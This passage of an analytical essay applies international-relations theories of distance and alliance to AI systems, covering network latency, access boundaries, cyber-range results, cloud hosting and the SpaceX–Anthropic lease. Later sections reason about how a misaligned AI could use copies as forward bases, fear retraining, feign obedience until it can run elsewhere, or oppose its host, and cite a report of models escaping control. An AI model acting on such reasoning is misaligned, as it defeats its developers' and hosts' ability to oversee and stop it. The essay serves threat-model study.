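Here $N$ is the number of countries, $x_i$ is the number of attacks from country $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight based on the two countries' locations. The product in the numerator is positive when both countries are above average or both are below it. So $I$ is close to 1 if neighbours are alike and close to 0 if location makes no difference. $I$ averaged 0.022 and did not exceed 0.038 in any week, so a high number of attacks from one country was almost no help in predicting the number from its neighbours.

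Wang and Kim then looked at changes over time. They removed the part of each country's share of attacks that factors such as income, internet use and crime rate could explain. For each pair of countries, they then calculated how closely the unexplained parts rose and fell together over a year. This correlation weakened only slightly with distance. An extra 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Washington to Tokyo, lowered it by 0.03, and being neighbours raised it by 0.05.

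Those figures exclude every pair with a negative correlation, about 40 percent of the observations. This choice is questionable because the correlation is the study's outcome variable. With all 7,725 observations included, the effect of 10,000 kilometres is about three times as large, at nearly 0.10, and the effect of being neighbours is no longer statistically significant.

Wang and Kim conclude that attackers choose targets partly by location, but their data cannot show this. The reports recorded the country each attack came from, not the country it targeted. Even the recorded origin may not be where the attacker was, because an attacker in one country can control a hijacked computer in another. The study found that attacks from nearby countries followed slightly similar trends. That could happen because criminals in the region used the same methods, or because the same software flaw was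 common there, wherever the victims were.

Another of Wang and Kim's results fits Mansted's point about law. Fewer attacks came from countries that had signed the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty under which governments help each other investigate and prosecute. Distance also mattered less between countries that differed in whether or when they had signed. Wang and Kim suggest that attackers may have moved their control servers to distant countries outside the treaty. If so, being outside the treaty mattered more to them than distance.

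*The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) provides more direct evidence because it records both the attacker and the target. Valeriano and Maness collected every incident they could find between rival states, meaning pairs with a history of hostility, and counted 110 incidents and 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 active rivalries (16 percent) had any cyber conflict. Most of the disputes were between states in the same region, as they had predicted, which counts against the idea that networks make every country equally near.

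But rival states are usually near each other anyway. If 80 percent of rivalries and 80 percent of cyber disputes were regional, knowing the distance between two rivals would not help us predict whether they had a cyber dispute. Distance would still help explain why they became rivals. The sample also leaves out attacks between states that were not rivals, and undiscovered attacks, which may have come from anywhere.

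On balance, the evidence suggests that distance does predict who attacks whom online. Most of the recorded cyber disputes between states were regional, though it is unclear how much of this pattern would remain after accounting for existing rivalries. On land, neighbours might fight more because they can reach each other or because they have more to quarrel about. Almost any state can reach any other online, so the regional pattern favours the second explanation, at least for cyber conflict. If the same is true of AI systems, sharing something scarce might matter more than being easy to attack. However, the data come from decisions people made in the 2000s, long before AI models could carry out attacks.

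### Does distance change how threatened people feel?

In Walt's theory, alliances depend on how threatening a power looks, so whether distance matters in cyberspace is the most important question for his idea of proximity. It is also the question with the least evidence.

In a post for the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, Maness and Valeriano examined how relations between rivals changed after a cyber incident, using weekly scores from 2001 to 2011 for how hostile or cooperative each pair was. Most kinds of attack had no statistically significant effect, but denial-of-service attacks made relations worse, even though they do little lasting damage. Rivals in the same region, most of which had territorial disputes, reacted negatively to cyber operations, while attacks from outside the region usually had little effect. Relations improved slightly after China attacked the United States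 or Japan, which they attribute in the American case to a deliberate policy of responding with diplomacy.

This is some evidence that governments take an attack from nearby more seriously. But a government's reaction doesn't directly measure how threatened it feels, since a frightened government may still respond quietly. The territorial disputes also make the result hard to interpret, because an attack by a neighbour that claims part of your country may look like preparation for something worse, while the same attack by a distant state may not.

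In September 2020, ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf. *Trust at Risk* (2024), by Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler, reports their survey of 707 Germans after the attack. Studies of terrorism usually find that people close to an attack suffer the strongest effects. The survey found the opposite, with political trust highest among people near Düsseldorf and lowest among those far away. Gomez and Shandler suggest that people without direct experience of the attack imagined consequences worse than the real ones.

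The Council on Foreign Relations article *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust* describes the same research and reports that 83 percent of respondents lost at least some trust and 32 percent lost nearly all of it. It calls the respondents local residents, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between near and distant people. It also reports that strong emotional reactions faded once people learned more about the attack, which would fit the idea that distant people worried more because they didn't know the details.

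The survey is often relevant to arguments about distance, but it does not test Walt's claim. It measured trust in government, which can fall because people think the authorities are incompetent, even if they feel safe. More importantly, it measured people's distance from the victim, whereas Walt's proximity is distance from the power that might attack. Gomez and Shandler identify the attackers as Russian hackers, who were far away from Germans in Düsseldorf and elsewhere alike. A direct test would describe the same attack to everyone and vary only the attacker's location, preferably both with and without a quarrel between the two countries.

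## What would count as distance for an AI system?

Physical distance did little to slow the cyberattacks on Georgia, while the main obstacle for Stuxnet at Natanz was the lack of a network connection. A measure of distance for AI systems therefore has to include obstacles other than physical distance. One way is to follow Schelling and measure distance by the resources needed to cross it.

Digital distance can then mean how much money, time or computing power an actor needs to use a capability against a target, or how likely the attempt is to fail. This extends Schelling's point, which was about countries, to AI systems. The term has no settled meaning in AI research.

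Distance in this sense depends on direction. A host's engineer may be able to delete a model with one command, while the model would have to get past several barriers to access the engineer's account. Distance also depends on the task, because deleting a file takes only a few bytes of instructions, while stealing it means transferring the whole file. It has to be measured separately for each copy of a model, since two copies of the same weights may have very different defences.

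Four quantities could stand in for miles: latency, bandwidth, the number of access boundaries, and dependence on another actor's machines.

### Latency

Latency is the closest of these to ordinary distance, because no signal can travel faster than light. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) write the time needed to send a message as

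$$T = \frac{M}{B} + \frac{D}{v},$$

where $M$ is the size of the message, $B$ the bandwidth, $D$ the distance and $v$ the speed of the signal. In ordinary optical fibre, $v$ is about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each kilometre takes 5 microseconds. A distance of 16 km costs about 0.08 milliseconds one way, and 4,000 km costs about 20 milliseconds. Fibre with a hollow core lets light travel at close to its speed in a vacuum, which cuts the delay by a third, and physics allows almost no improvement beyond that.

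Suppose an AI agent attacks a network 4,000 km away, sends 10,000 commands and waits for a reply to each. The fibre adds 40 milliseconds per command, or less than seven minutes in total, which is negligible in an attack that lasts many hours.

Training a model is much more sensitive to delay. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different parts of the training text. After every step, the groups must average the changes they calculated before continuing. Engineers reduce some of the waiting by sending the results for one layer while the chips are still calculating the next, but if the messages take too long, the chips sit idle.

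Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated training versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, across two data centres with up to 8,192 chips between them. Below 10 km, the chips could keep calculating during nearly all of the delay. Between 10 and 100 km, training slowed only a little. At 1,000 km, training the larger version on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km, compared with about 4 times on the older A100. Faster chips finish their calculations sooner, so they spend more of their time waiting for data.

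The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The two multipliers are hard to reconcile: an H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, and the fibre delays both equally, so the H100's slowdown should be at most about three times the A100's, not six times. Corning employees also wrote the entire study, and Corning makes optical fibre, which matters because one of the study's conclusions is that better fibre would help.

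Even inside one cluster, latency rises in steps because signals pass through more switches, rather than simply following the length of the cable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster spread over several buildings. Compared with two chips in the same rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone of the cluster, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. The engineers therefore keep each copy of the model in training within one zone or data centre, and let only the exchanges that tolerate delay run between buildings.

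Latency doesn't account for permission. Two tenants' programs on one server may be microseconds apart yet unable to affect each other, while an administrator on another continent can delete both.

### Can developers train a model across distant sites?

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reportedly had latency problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre it later leased to Anthropic, to two other campuses over a distance of little more than ten miles. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), ageing network equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problems worse.

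The length of the fibre was probably not the main problem. Ten miles adds about 0.08 milliseconds (80 microseconds), near the bottom of the range where the Corning simulation found little slowdown. But *Agora* (2026), a project to train language models over the public internet, notes that large-scale training normally assumes delays of less than 10 microseconds between chips. Software tuned for one building could therefore perform badly across ten miles, even though better-adapted software would not.

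The mix of chips would have caused trouble at any distance, because every training step has to wait for the slowest chip. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* cites an estimate by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that the site had about 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. xAI reportedly got only 11 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically get 40 percent or more. So Colossus 1 is weak evidence that ten miles is far, and somewhat better evidence that the equipment at each end can matter more than the distance.

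Researchers have made progress on training across longer distances, mostly in simulations and small tests. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a shift from training in one data centre towards training in several. It reports a test system of 64 Huawei chips at three sites, whereas Colossus 1 has more than 3,000 times as many chips.

*GeoTrain* (2026) simulated three sites and let planning software decide where to do the work. When the links between sites were slow, the software put everything at one site. With more bandwidth, using several sites became worthwhile, even with a base delay of 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,000 km of fibre. This differs from the 26-fold slowdown at 1,000 km in Corning's simulation because the two divide the work differently. Corning's data centres exchange results for every layer of the model, while GeoTrain's software can give different layers to different sites,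 which leaves less to send between them. The effective distance between two sites for training therefore depends partly on how well engineers divide the work.

Agora goes further and tries to do without the three things it lists as requirements of centralised training: fast links of known layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. But *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey from October 2026, still attributes recent progress almost entirely to a few large companies with vast, centralised computing centres.

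Running a trained model on widely separated chips is much easier than training one on them. Tom's Hardware explains that Anthropic could use Colossus 1 to answer customers' queries because this does not require the chips to stay closely synchronized. Distance therefore weakens an AI system's ability to build a stronger successor more than its ability to act. Chips scattered over several continents could run thousands of copies at full strength, but could not easily train the next model together.

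### Bandwidth

For moving weights, bandwidth matters far more than latency. Sending a terabyte would take ten seconds over the 800-gigabit links in the Corning simulation, about two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Crossing a continent adds 20 milliseconds, which is negligible in all three cases.

Training, too, is limited mainly by bandwidth until a link has enough of it, and after that by latency. Synchronising copies of a model can mean sending gigabytes at a time, which becomes impractical over slow long-distance links, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026). GeoTrain's simulated links carried between 0.5 and 100 gigabits per second, and within that range, adding bandwidth changed which plan was best. Papavasileiou and colleagues started from 800 gigabits per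 second, and when they doubled this for a smaller cluster, the share of delay that the chips could hide rose by less than one percentage point.

People can set bandwidth, unlike the speed of light. A host worried about theft could limit how fast data leaves its building, so that copying the weights would take days and someone would have more time to notice. A thief with physical access could get around the limit by carrying out a drive.

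But limits on bandwidth do little against attacks that need only a short message. A slow connection makes an AI system's weights much harder to steal but not much harder to destroy, because a command to delete them fits in a few bytes. So does a password, and an email that persuades an employee to grant access is hardly larger.

### Access boundaries

In Boulding's model, strength declines gradually with distance. An access boundary reduces it in a single step, much like the entry fee in Adamson and Kimbrough's experiment. An attacker loses almost no strength reaching a login page, but may lose all of it there if it can't get past.

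A simple model shows how such steps add up. Suppose an actor with home strength $H$ has the same chance $p$ of passing each boundary, a failure at any of them ends the attempt, and the chances are independent, meaning that success or failure at one does not affect the others. Its expected strength behind $n$ boundaries is then

$$S_n = H p^n.$$

If $p = 0.5$, expected strength falls to 0.125 of home strength after three boundaries and below 1 percent after seven. If $p = 0.95$, it is still 0.86 of home strength after three boundaries and takes ninety to fall below 1 percent. These values of $p$ are only illustrations, and nobody has measured $p$ for real boundaries.

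Logarithms turn the same model into a measure of distance. Each boundary adds $-\ln p$ to the total distance $d$, where $p$ is the chance of passing it, so $S = He^{-d}$. A boundary adds 0.69 if $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.05 if $p$ is 0.95. If an attacker became skilled enough to raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 at every boundary, its distance from the same target would shrink by a factor of more than thirteen, even if the boundaries had not changed. The model can also include boundaries of different difficulty, because their distances add up.

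Expected strength hides a difference between access boundaries and distance in Boulding's model. In his example, A has 100 points at home and B has 60. If distance reduces A to 12.5 points, B is safe. If A instead faces three boundaries and has a 0.5 chance of crossing each, its expected strength at the target is also 12.5. But seven attempts in eight fail completely and the other arrives with all 100 points, so B is exposed one time in eight. Attacks across access boundaries are therefore gambles, and Schelling complained that Boulding's model had no room for gambles.

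Independence is also a strong assumption. If one stolen password opens all three boundaries, the chance of passing all three stays at 0.5. If a failed login alerts the defenders, the later boundaries become harder to pass. With four independent tries at each boundary, an attacker with an even chance per try would pass all three about 82 percent of the time. A boundary is therefore much stronger if someone is watching it and can stop the attacker after the first failure.

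The number of boundaries is also a poor measure of distance unless we know who wants to cross them. A login that keeps out a stranger delays an authorised administrator by a few seconds. The same computer can therefore be much nearer to its owner than to everyone else, even if they are all in the same room.

### How well do current models get past boundaries?

The best recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest range in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

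The range, called Zero Energy, represents the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute's accompanying technical report, describes a network designed around likely threats and reviewed by security experts. The institute had deliberately left a route for models to find on earlier ranges, but it left none on Zero Energy.

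GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

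If distance is the cost of bringing a capability to bear, these prices measure it almost directly. The median cost of getting through the same network fell by 61 percent from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did not get through the network within the time and budget the institute allowed, though it might have with more of either. These results are good evidence that the gradient is flattening for AI systems that attack networks.

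It is less clear how much the gradient has flattened for well-defended networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people monitoring for intruders and responding to them. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no login credentials. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, and the models had no internet access.

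The most serious gap is the lack of defenders. In the model above, a boundary is strong partly because someone may notice a failed attempt, and nobody could do so here. The small number of runs also leaves some doubt about the true success rate. An AI model with a 78 percent chance of success on each run would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. However, the institute regards the result as a minimum, since models may do better with more resources or better instructions.

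Results on an easier range show how quickly small improvements add up. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack that the AI Security Institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

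If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a 30 percent success rate over 32 steps would imply about a 96.3 percent chance of completing each step, and a 60 percent rate would imply about 98.4 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. The steps were not all access boundaries, and the assumption of independence is only roughly right. With equally hard, independent steps, the first version would have averaged about 18 completed steps, but it averaged 22, which suggests that the later steps were harder than the earlier ones.

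Tests on other systems give similar evidence, but many targets still resist attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also crossed boundaries without permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped human control and hacked another company.

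These tests all measure attack, but the same abilities could help defenders find and repair weaknesses before anyone uses them. Something similar happened with distance between states, where better transport flattened the gradient and anti-access weapons steepened it again. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger for networks.

### Dependence on another actor's machines

Latency, bandwidth and boundaries all affect how hard it is for one actor to reach another. With dependence, one actor already controls something the other needs to function, so it has no distance to cross. Boulding's model has no equivalent, because a country's home strength in that model is its own and an enemy has to travel to reduce it.

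One measure of dependence is the share of a system's capability that would disappear if another actor withdrew its machines. If a company hosts 900 of a model's 1,000 running copies and shuts them down, the system immediately loses 90 percent of its copies. If someone can restart 600 of them elsewhere within a day, the loss falls to 30 percent. Dependence therefore varies with how long the system has had to recover, and a system with several possible hosts depends less on any one of them.

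An AI agent may depend on several actors at once. One company may own the chips that hold the weights, another the computer that runs the agent's sandbox, and a third the cable between them. Any of the three could stop the agent's work, and the second and third could do so without being able to read its weights.

The main weakness of dependence as a measure of distance is that it shows who could damage an AI system, but not how precisely they could do it or what they would lose by doing it. A power company can stop everything in a data centre, so by this standard it is as near to an AI system as the host is. But it can't pick out one model among thousands of programs, and it can't copy or alter the weights. Switching off the power would also hurt every other customer in the building.

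Measuring distance by dependence can give the opposite ranking from measuring it by access boundaries. A stranger's laptop may be on the same network as a model, with one weak password between them, while the host's head office is on another continent. The laptop is closer in latency and perhaps in access boundaries, but the host is closer in dependence because only it can shut down the machines as a matter of routine.

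### A copy elsewhere as a forward base

A copy of an AI system on a machine near its target could serve as a forward base. It would work with little delay and would not need to send much data over long distances, and it might already be inside some of the access boundaries.

Suppose a target lies behind three boundaries and a system has an even chance of passing each. From outside, it reaches the target one time in eight. A copy inside the first two boundaries has only one left to cross and succeeds half the time. If the system has to break through the first two to place the copy there, it succeeds only one time in four, but it has to succeed only once, and every later attempt starts from inside. If the target's owner installs the model as an ordinary product, the copy gets past those boundaries with permission.

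The setup error in the Zero Energy test had a similar effect. According to Thesis9, the models started as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. Their success rates therefore reflect what a system can do from a forward base more than how easily it could establish one. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. The difference in success rates would be a fairly direct estimate of how much a forward base helps an AI system.

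Copying an AI system's weights takes nothing away from the original, whereas sending troops to a forward base leaves fewer to defend home. This favours an attacking AI system, which could in principle have a copy near every target without weakening itself anywhere. It would then make little sense to ask how far the system was from a target. Bueno de Mesquita avoided this problem for the British Empire by measuring distance from the place where most of its strength came from. For an AI system, the equivalent would be the place where it can get chips.

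Weights on a drive can't do anything by themselves. A terabyte of weights would need at least thirteen H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, not counting the model's working memory. The copy also needs electricity, software to run it, and a network connection to whatever it is meant to affect. Somebody has to pay for these resources, or the copy has to use them without their owner noticing. Chips are scarce and can run only so many copies at once, so a system with a fixed number of chips would have to choose where to use them, as a general does with a fixed number of troops.

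Models with published weights come closest to having forward bases everywhere, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them, but they are less capable than the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that they were about seven months behind on The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations had found a more general gap of 6 to 10 months.

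A copy may also stop serving the original's goals. Because the two do not share working memory, the original has to direct the copy by sending messages, and any message could reveal the connection between them. Whoever controls the hardware can retrain the copy, restrict it or give it different instructions. An enemy that captures a military base does not usually have such direct control over the garrison's loyalties.

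Finally, a copy goes out of date. The developer can train a stronger model at home, but a copy on thirteen chips has far too little computing power to do the same. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol left on a distant machine in July would still have been unable to solve Zero Energy under the institute's conditions in November, when its successors were solving it in every completed run.

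## Is the company that hosts a model its nearest threat?

The company that hosts a model is its nearest neighbour if nearness is measured by dependence, because the model runs on that company's machines. The host can reach the model without crossing a network or guessing a password. But the host may not be the first power that a misaligned AI system would balance against if it chose allies by threat, because two companies usually have direct access to a model, and they can do different things with it.

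### What can a company with direct access do to a model?

The company that hosts a model can stop it by ending the programs that run it. The company can also retrain the model, changing its weights so that it behaves differently, and read its activity, such as the text it produces and the commands it sends. It can cut the model's compute so that fewer copies run, and it can delete the weights.

A misaligned system would have more reason to fear some of these than others. A stopped model can run again as long as its weights survive, and deletion is final only if it removes every copy. Retraining could be worse for a system that cares about its goals, because the retrained model keeps the old one's abilities and uses them for different goals. The nearest equivalent for a state is a defeat after which the victor installs a new government. Reading a model's activity does not damage it, but it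 is one of the main ways a company could discover that the model was misaligned.

When a developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, the two companies' powers divide roughly as follows.

| Power | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Can shut down every copy it runs, at any host | Can shut down every copy on its own machines |
| Retrain it | Does this routinely, and can replace the version customers use | Would first need usable weights, and would change only its own copy |
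| Read its activity | Usually keeps logs of the services it runs | Controls the machines, but contracts and encryption may keep it out |
| Cut its compute | Can give the chips to another model | Can take the chips away from the developer |
| Delete its weights | Can delete every copy it controls | Can delete the copies on its own machines |

The host can act on the model only on its own property, while the developer can do so at every site it uses to run the model. The developer is also the only one of the two that normally retrains the model. To do that, the host would have to take the weights from the developer, which is its customer.

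The division changes when a host sells access to somebody else's model as its own service. On its ready-made platforms, Microsoft manages the computing infrastructure, the training environments and the hosting software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the developer may then lack operational control over the machines and be unable to switch them to research. It estimates that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on computing power equal to up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. For Claude, such services used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Different companies can therefore have day-to-day control of two copies of the same model.

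### How often are the developer and the host different companies?

According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so for these two large developers, the developer and the host are nearly always different companies. In 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google and added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division get their chips from their parent companies, so one company has all five powers over each lab's models.

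A developer with several hosts may still depend heavily on one of them. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. That was about two-fifths of Anthropic's total of around 1.2 million. The fraction is rough because the total rests partly on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

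Hosts also have interests of their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic said these companies might put their own computing needs first or learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

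To reduce this dependence, Anthropic spent years building software that distributes work across different hosts and types of chip. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases computing power in dedicated data centres. Partners will still secure the buildings and electricity and manage the sites, so even there another company will be able to turn off the power.

### The SpaceX lease

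The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic shows in unusual detail what a host can do to a developer, because both companies disclosed its terms when they went public. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* puts its size at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Grok had too few users to fill the data centre, while demand for Claude was growing 80-fold a year and Anthropic had planned for only tenfold.

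Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's first public filing. Either side could leave with 90 days' notice. A week later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company had not made a multiyear commitment. In a Reuters story carried by The Standard, he described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice. He said the short term was SpaceX's idea and the company might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight".

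The terms then changed. The financial newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's final prospectus from June with Anthropic's from October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full capacity |
| Total price | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
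| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The June terms ruled out notice for the first three months. Those months plus the 90-day notice period come to about 180 days, so Musk and the prospectus may have been describing the same arrangement. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* instead counts the notice period on top of the 180 days. Either way, the October terms gave Anthropic more time before SpaceX could leave.

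Ninety days is ample time to move a model's weights, which takes hours over a fast link, but finding chips to run them on is much harder. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) analyses the revised prospectus that Anthropic filed in November. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments involved termination rights or conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, and Anthropic expected to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027. SpaceX could therefore leave months before much of the possible replacement capacity arrived.

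According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed $5.0 billion to short-term commitments, without naming the supplier. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the same quarter. If these were the same payments, SpaceX supplied roughly half of Anthropic's computing by cost. Its share of capacity was smaller, because Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing than for comparable long-term capacity.

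SpaceX in turn depended on Anthropic, which provided 34.5 percent of its revenue for the quarter. But SpaceX had told American regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the machines. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if chips became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same machines at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if computing became cheap. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

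### Can SpaceX take the machines back if Claude does harm?

Soon after Anthropic announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would rent compute to companies that worked to make their AI good for humanity, but he claimed the right to "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

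It is unclear whether SpaceX has this right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, notes that the condition was missing from the press release and may not be in the contract. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two prospectuses cover price, length and notice, but not harm. Later in May, Musk also promised "a reasonable off-ramp", which fits poorly with sudden removal. One investor told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than the person in charge of it, since Musk has a history of changing his mind.

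The contract affects what SpaceX would owe Anthropic for cutting it off, and so how likely SpaceX is to do it, but not how close SpaceX is to the model. Staff at the data centre could switch off the machines in minutes with or without a legal right to do so. In Walt's terms, the doubt about the clause concerns SpaceX's intentions rather than its proximity.

Reclaiming the machines would also take computing power away from everything Anthropic ran at the site, including models that had done no harm, and would leave copies at Amazon and Google running. Only Anthropic could withdraw one model everywhere it ran and keep the rest working.

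### What do companies expect of the models they run?

Some developers try to settle in advance how a model should respond to these powers. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers the models Microsoft develops, but Microsoft also hosts models from other developers.

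In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies that use advanced models to treat every such model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He said an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task, and the controls on what the model can reach should sit outside it. In his view, the developer's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility.

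Nadella's security advice also applies to distance. External controls put more access boundaries between a model and the company's systems, while the emergency brake keeps the company's own path to the model short. He also advises companies not to let any important outcome depend on a single model. A company that did this would lose less by shutting a model down, so it would have less reason to hesitate.

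Both documents describe what Microsoft wants, so they are not evidence of how models behave. They also make Walt's theory harder to apply. A model that accepts shutdown because its developer trained it to has not judged the threat, so it is not siding with a threatening power. The theory could apply only to a system that had its own goals and considered what the company might do to them.

### Why a hosted model might balance against its host

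For a system of that kind, the loss-of-strength gradient gives a reason to fear the host. The host can use all of its strength against the model at once, while everyone else loses some of theirs in reaching it. A hostile government on another continent might have far greater resources, but it would have to break in or persuade somebody with access to act. On Walt's claim that nearby powers pose a greater threat than distant ones, other things equal, the host would be a greater threat than that government.

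Nearness could also make the host an easier target. A system that runs inside a company's network may already be past some of the company's outer defences, much like a copy at a forward base. If it tried to weaken one of the powers that threatened it, it might achieve more against the host than against any of the others.

This second argument assumes that the system acts from where its weights are, which is often false for agents. A model's weights may be on Amazon's machines while its sandbox is on a computer that a customer rents from Microsoft. Its commands then run on Microsoft's machines, and it may have no useful access to Amazon's systems. Amazon is best placed to stop the model, but the model can more easily reach Microsoft and the customer. A shared border puts two states close to each other, but the company that can most easily act against a model may not be the one the model can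 most easily act against.

### Why it might side with the host instead

Walt expects weak neighbours of a strong power to bandwagon, or side with the power that threatens them, more often than other states do, as Finland once did with the Soviet Union. A hosted model is in a weaker position than Finland was. Finland had an army and grew its own food, whereas the model gets its electricity, chips and network connection from the host that threatens it. Damage to the host could also damage the model.

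The analogy may understate a model's dependence on its host so much that "bandwagoning" is the wrong word. Walt's theory is about states that can choose whom to align with, even if the choice is a poor one, and a model that could only run where its host put it would have no such choice.

If the system does have a choice, it also matters whether the host's threat depends on how the system behaves. Musk's statement, taken at face value, makes SpaceX dangerous only to an AI that harms humanity, so a system could avoid the threat by behaving well, or at least by appearing to. If a host planned to delete the system regardless of its behavior, the system would gain nothing by obeying. A conditional threat from a nearby power should therefore encourage accommodation.

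Accommodation might also be temporary. Iran's government tried to conciliate the Soviet Union in 1946 before turning against it, and a hosted system might likewise obey only until it had somewhere else to run. From outside, this would be hard to tell apart from lasting cooperation, so a record of obedience is weak evidence that a system would not oppose its host if it could run elsewhere.

### What would decide between the two?

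A simple model, which is an application of the theory rather than a published result, shows what the choice depends on. Let a system's full capability count as 1, and let $s$ be the share that would survive if the host withdrew all its machines. While the system obeys the host, it can pursue its own goals only as well as if it had a share $a$ of its capability. The host may act against it anyway, with probability $q$. The expected value of accommodation is then

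$$V_{\text{acc}} = (1-q)a + qs.$$

Suppose the host always responds to opposition by withdrawing its machines. Opposition is then worth $V_{\text{opp}} = s$, and the difference between the two is

$$V_{\text{acc}} - V_{\text{opp}} = (1-q)(a-s).$$

Unless the host is certain to act, accommodation is better whenever $a$ is greater than $s$. The probability $q$ affects how much the system gains by choosing well, but not which choice is better. A more threatening host would not push the system towards balancing, because opposition does not reduce the threat.

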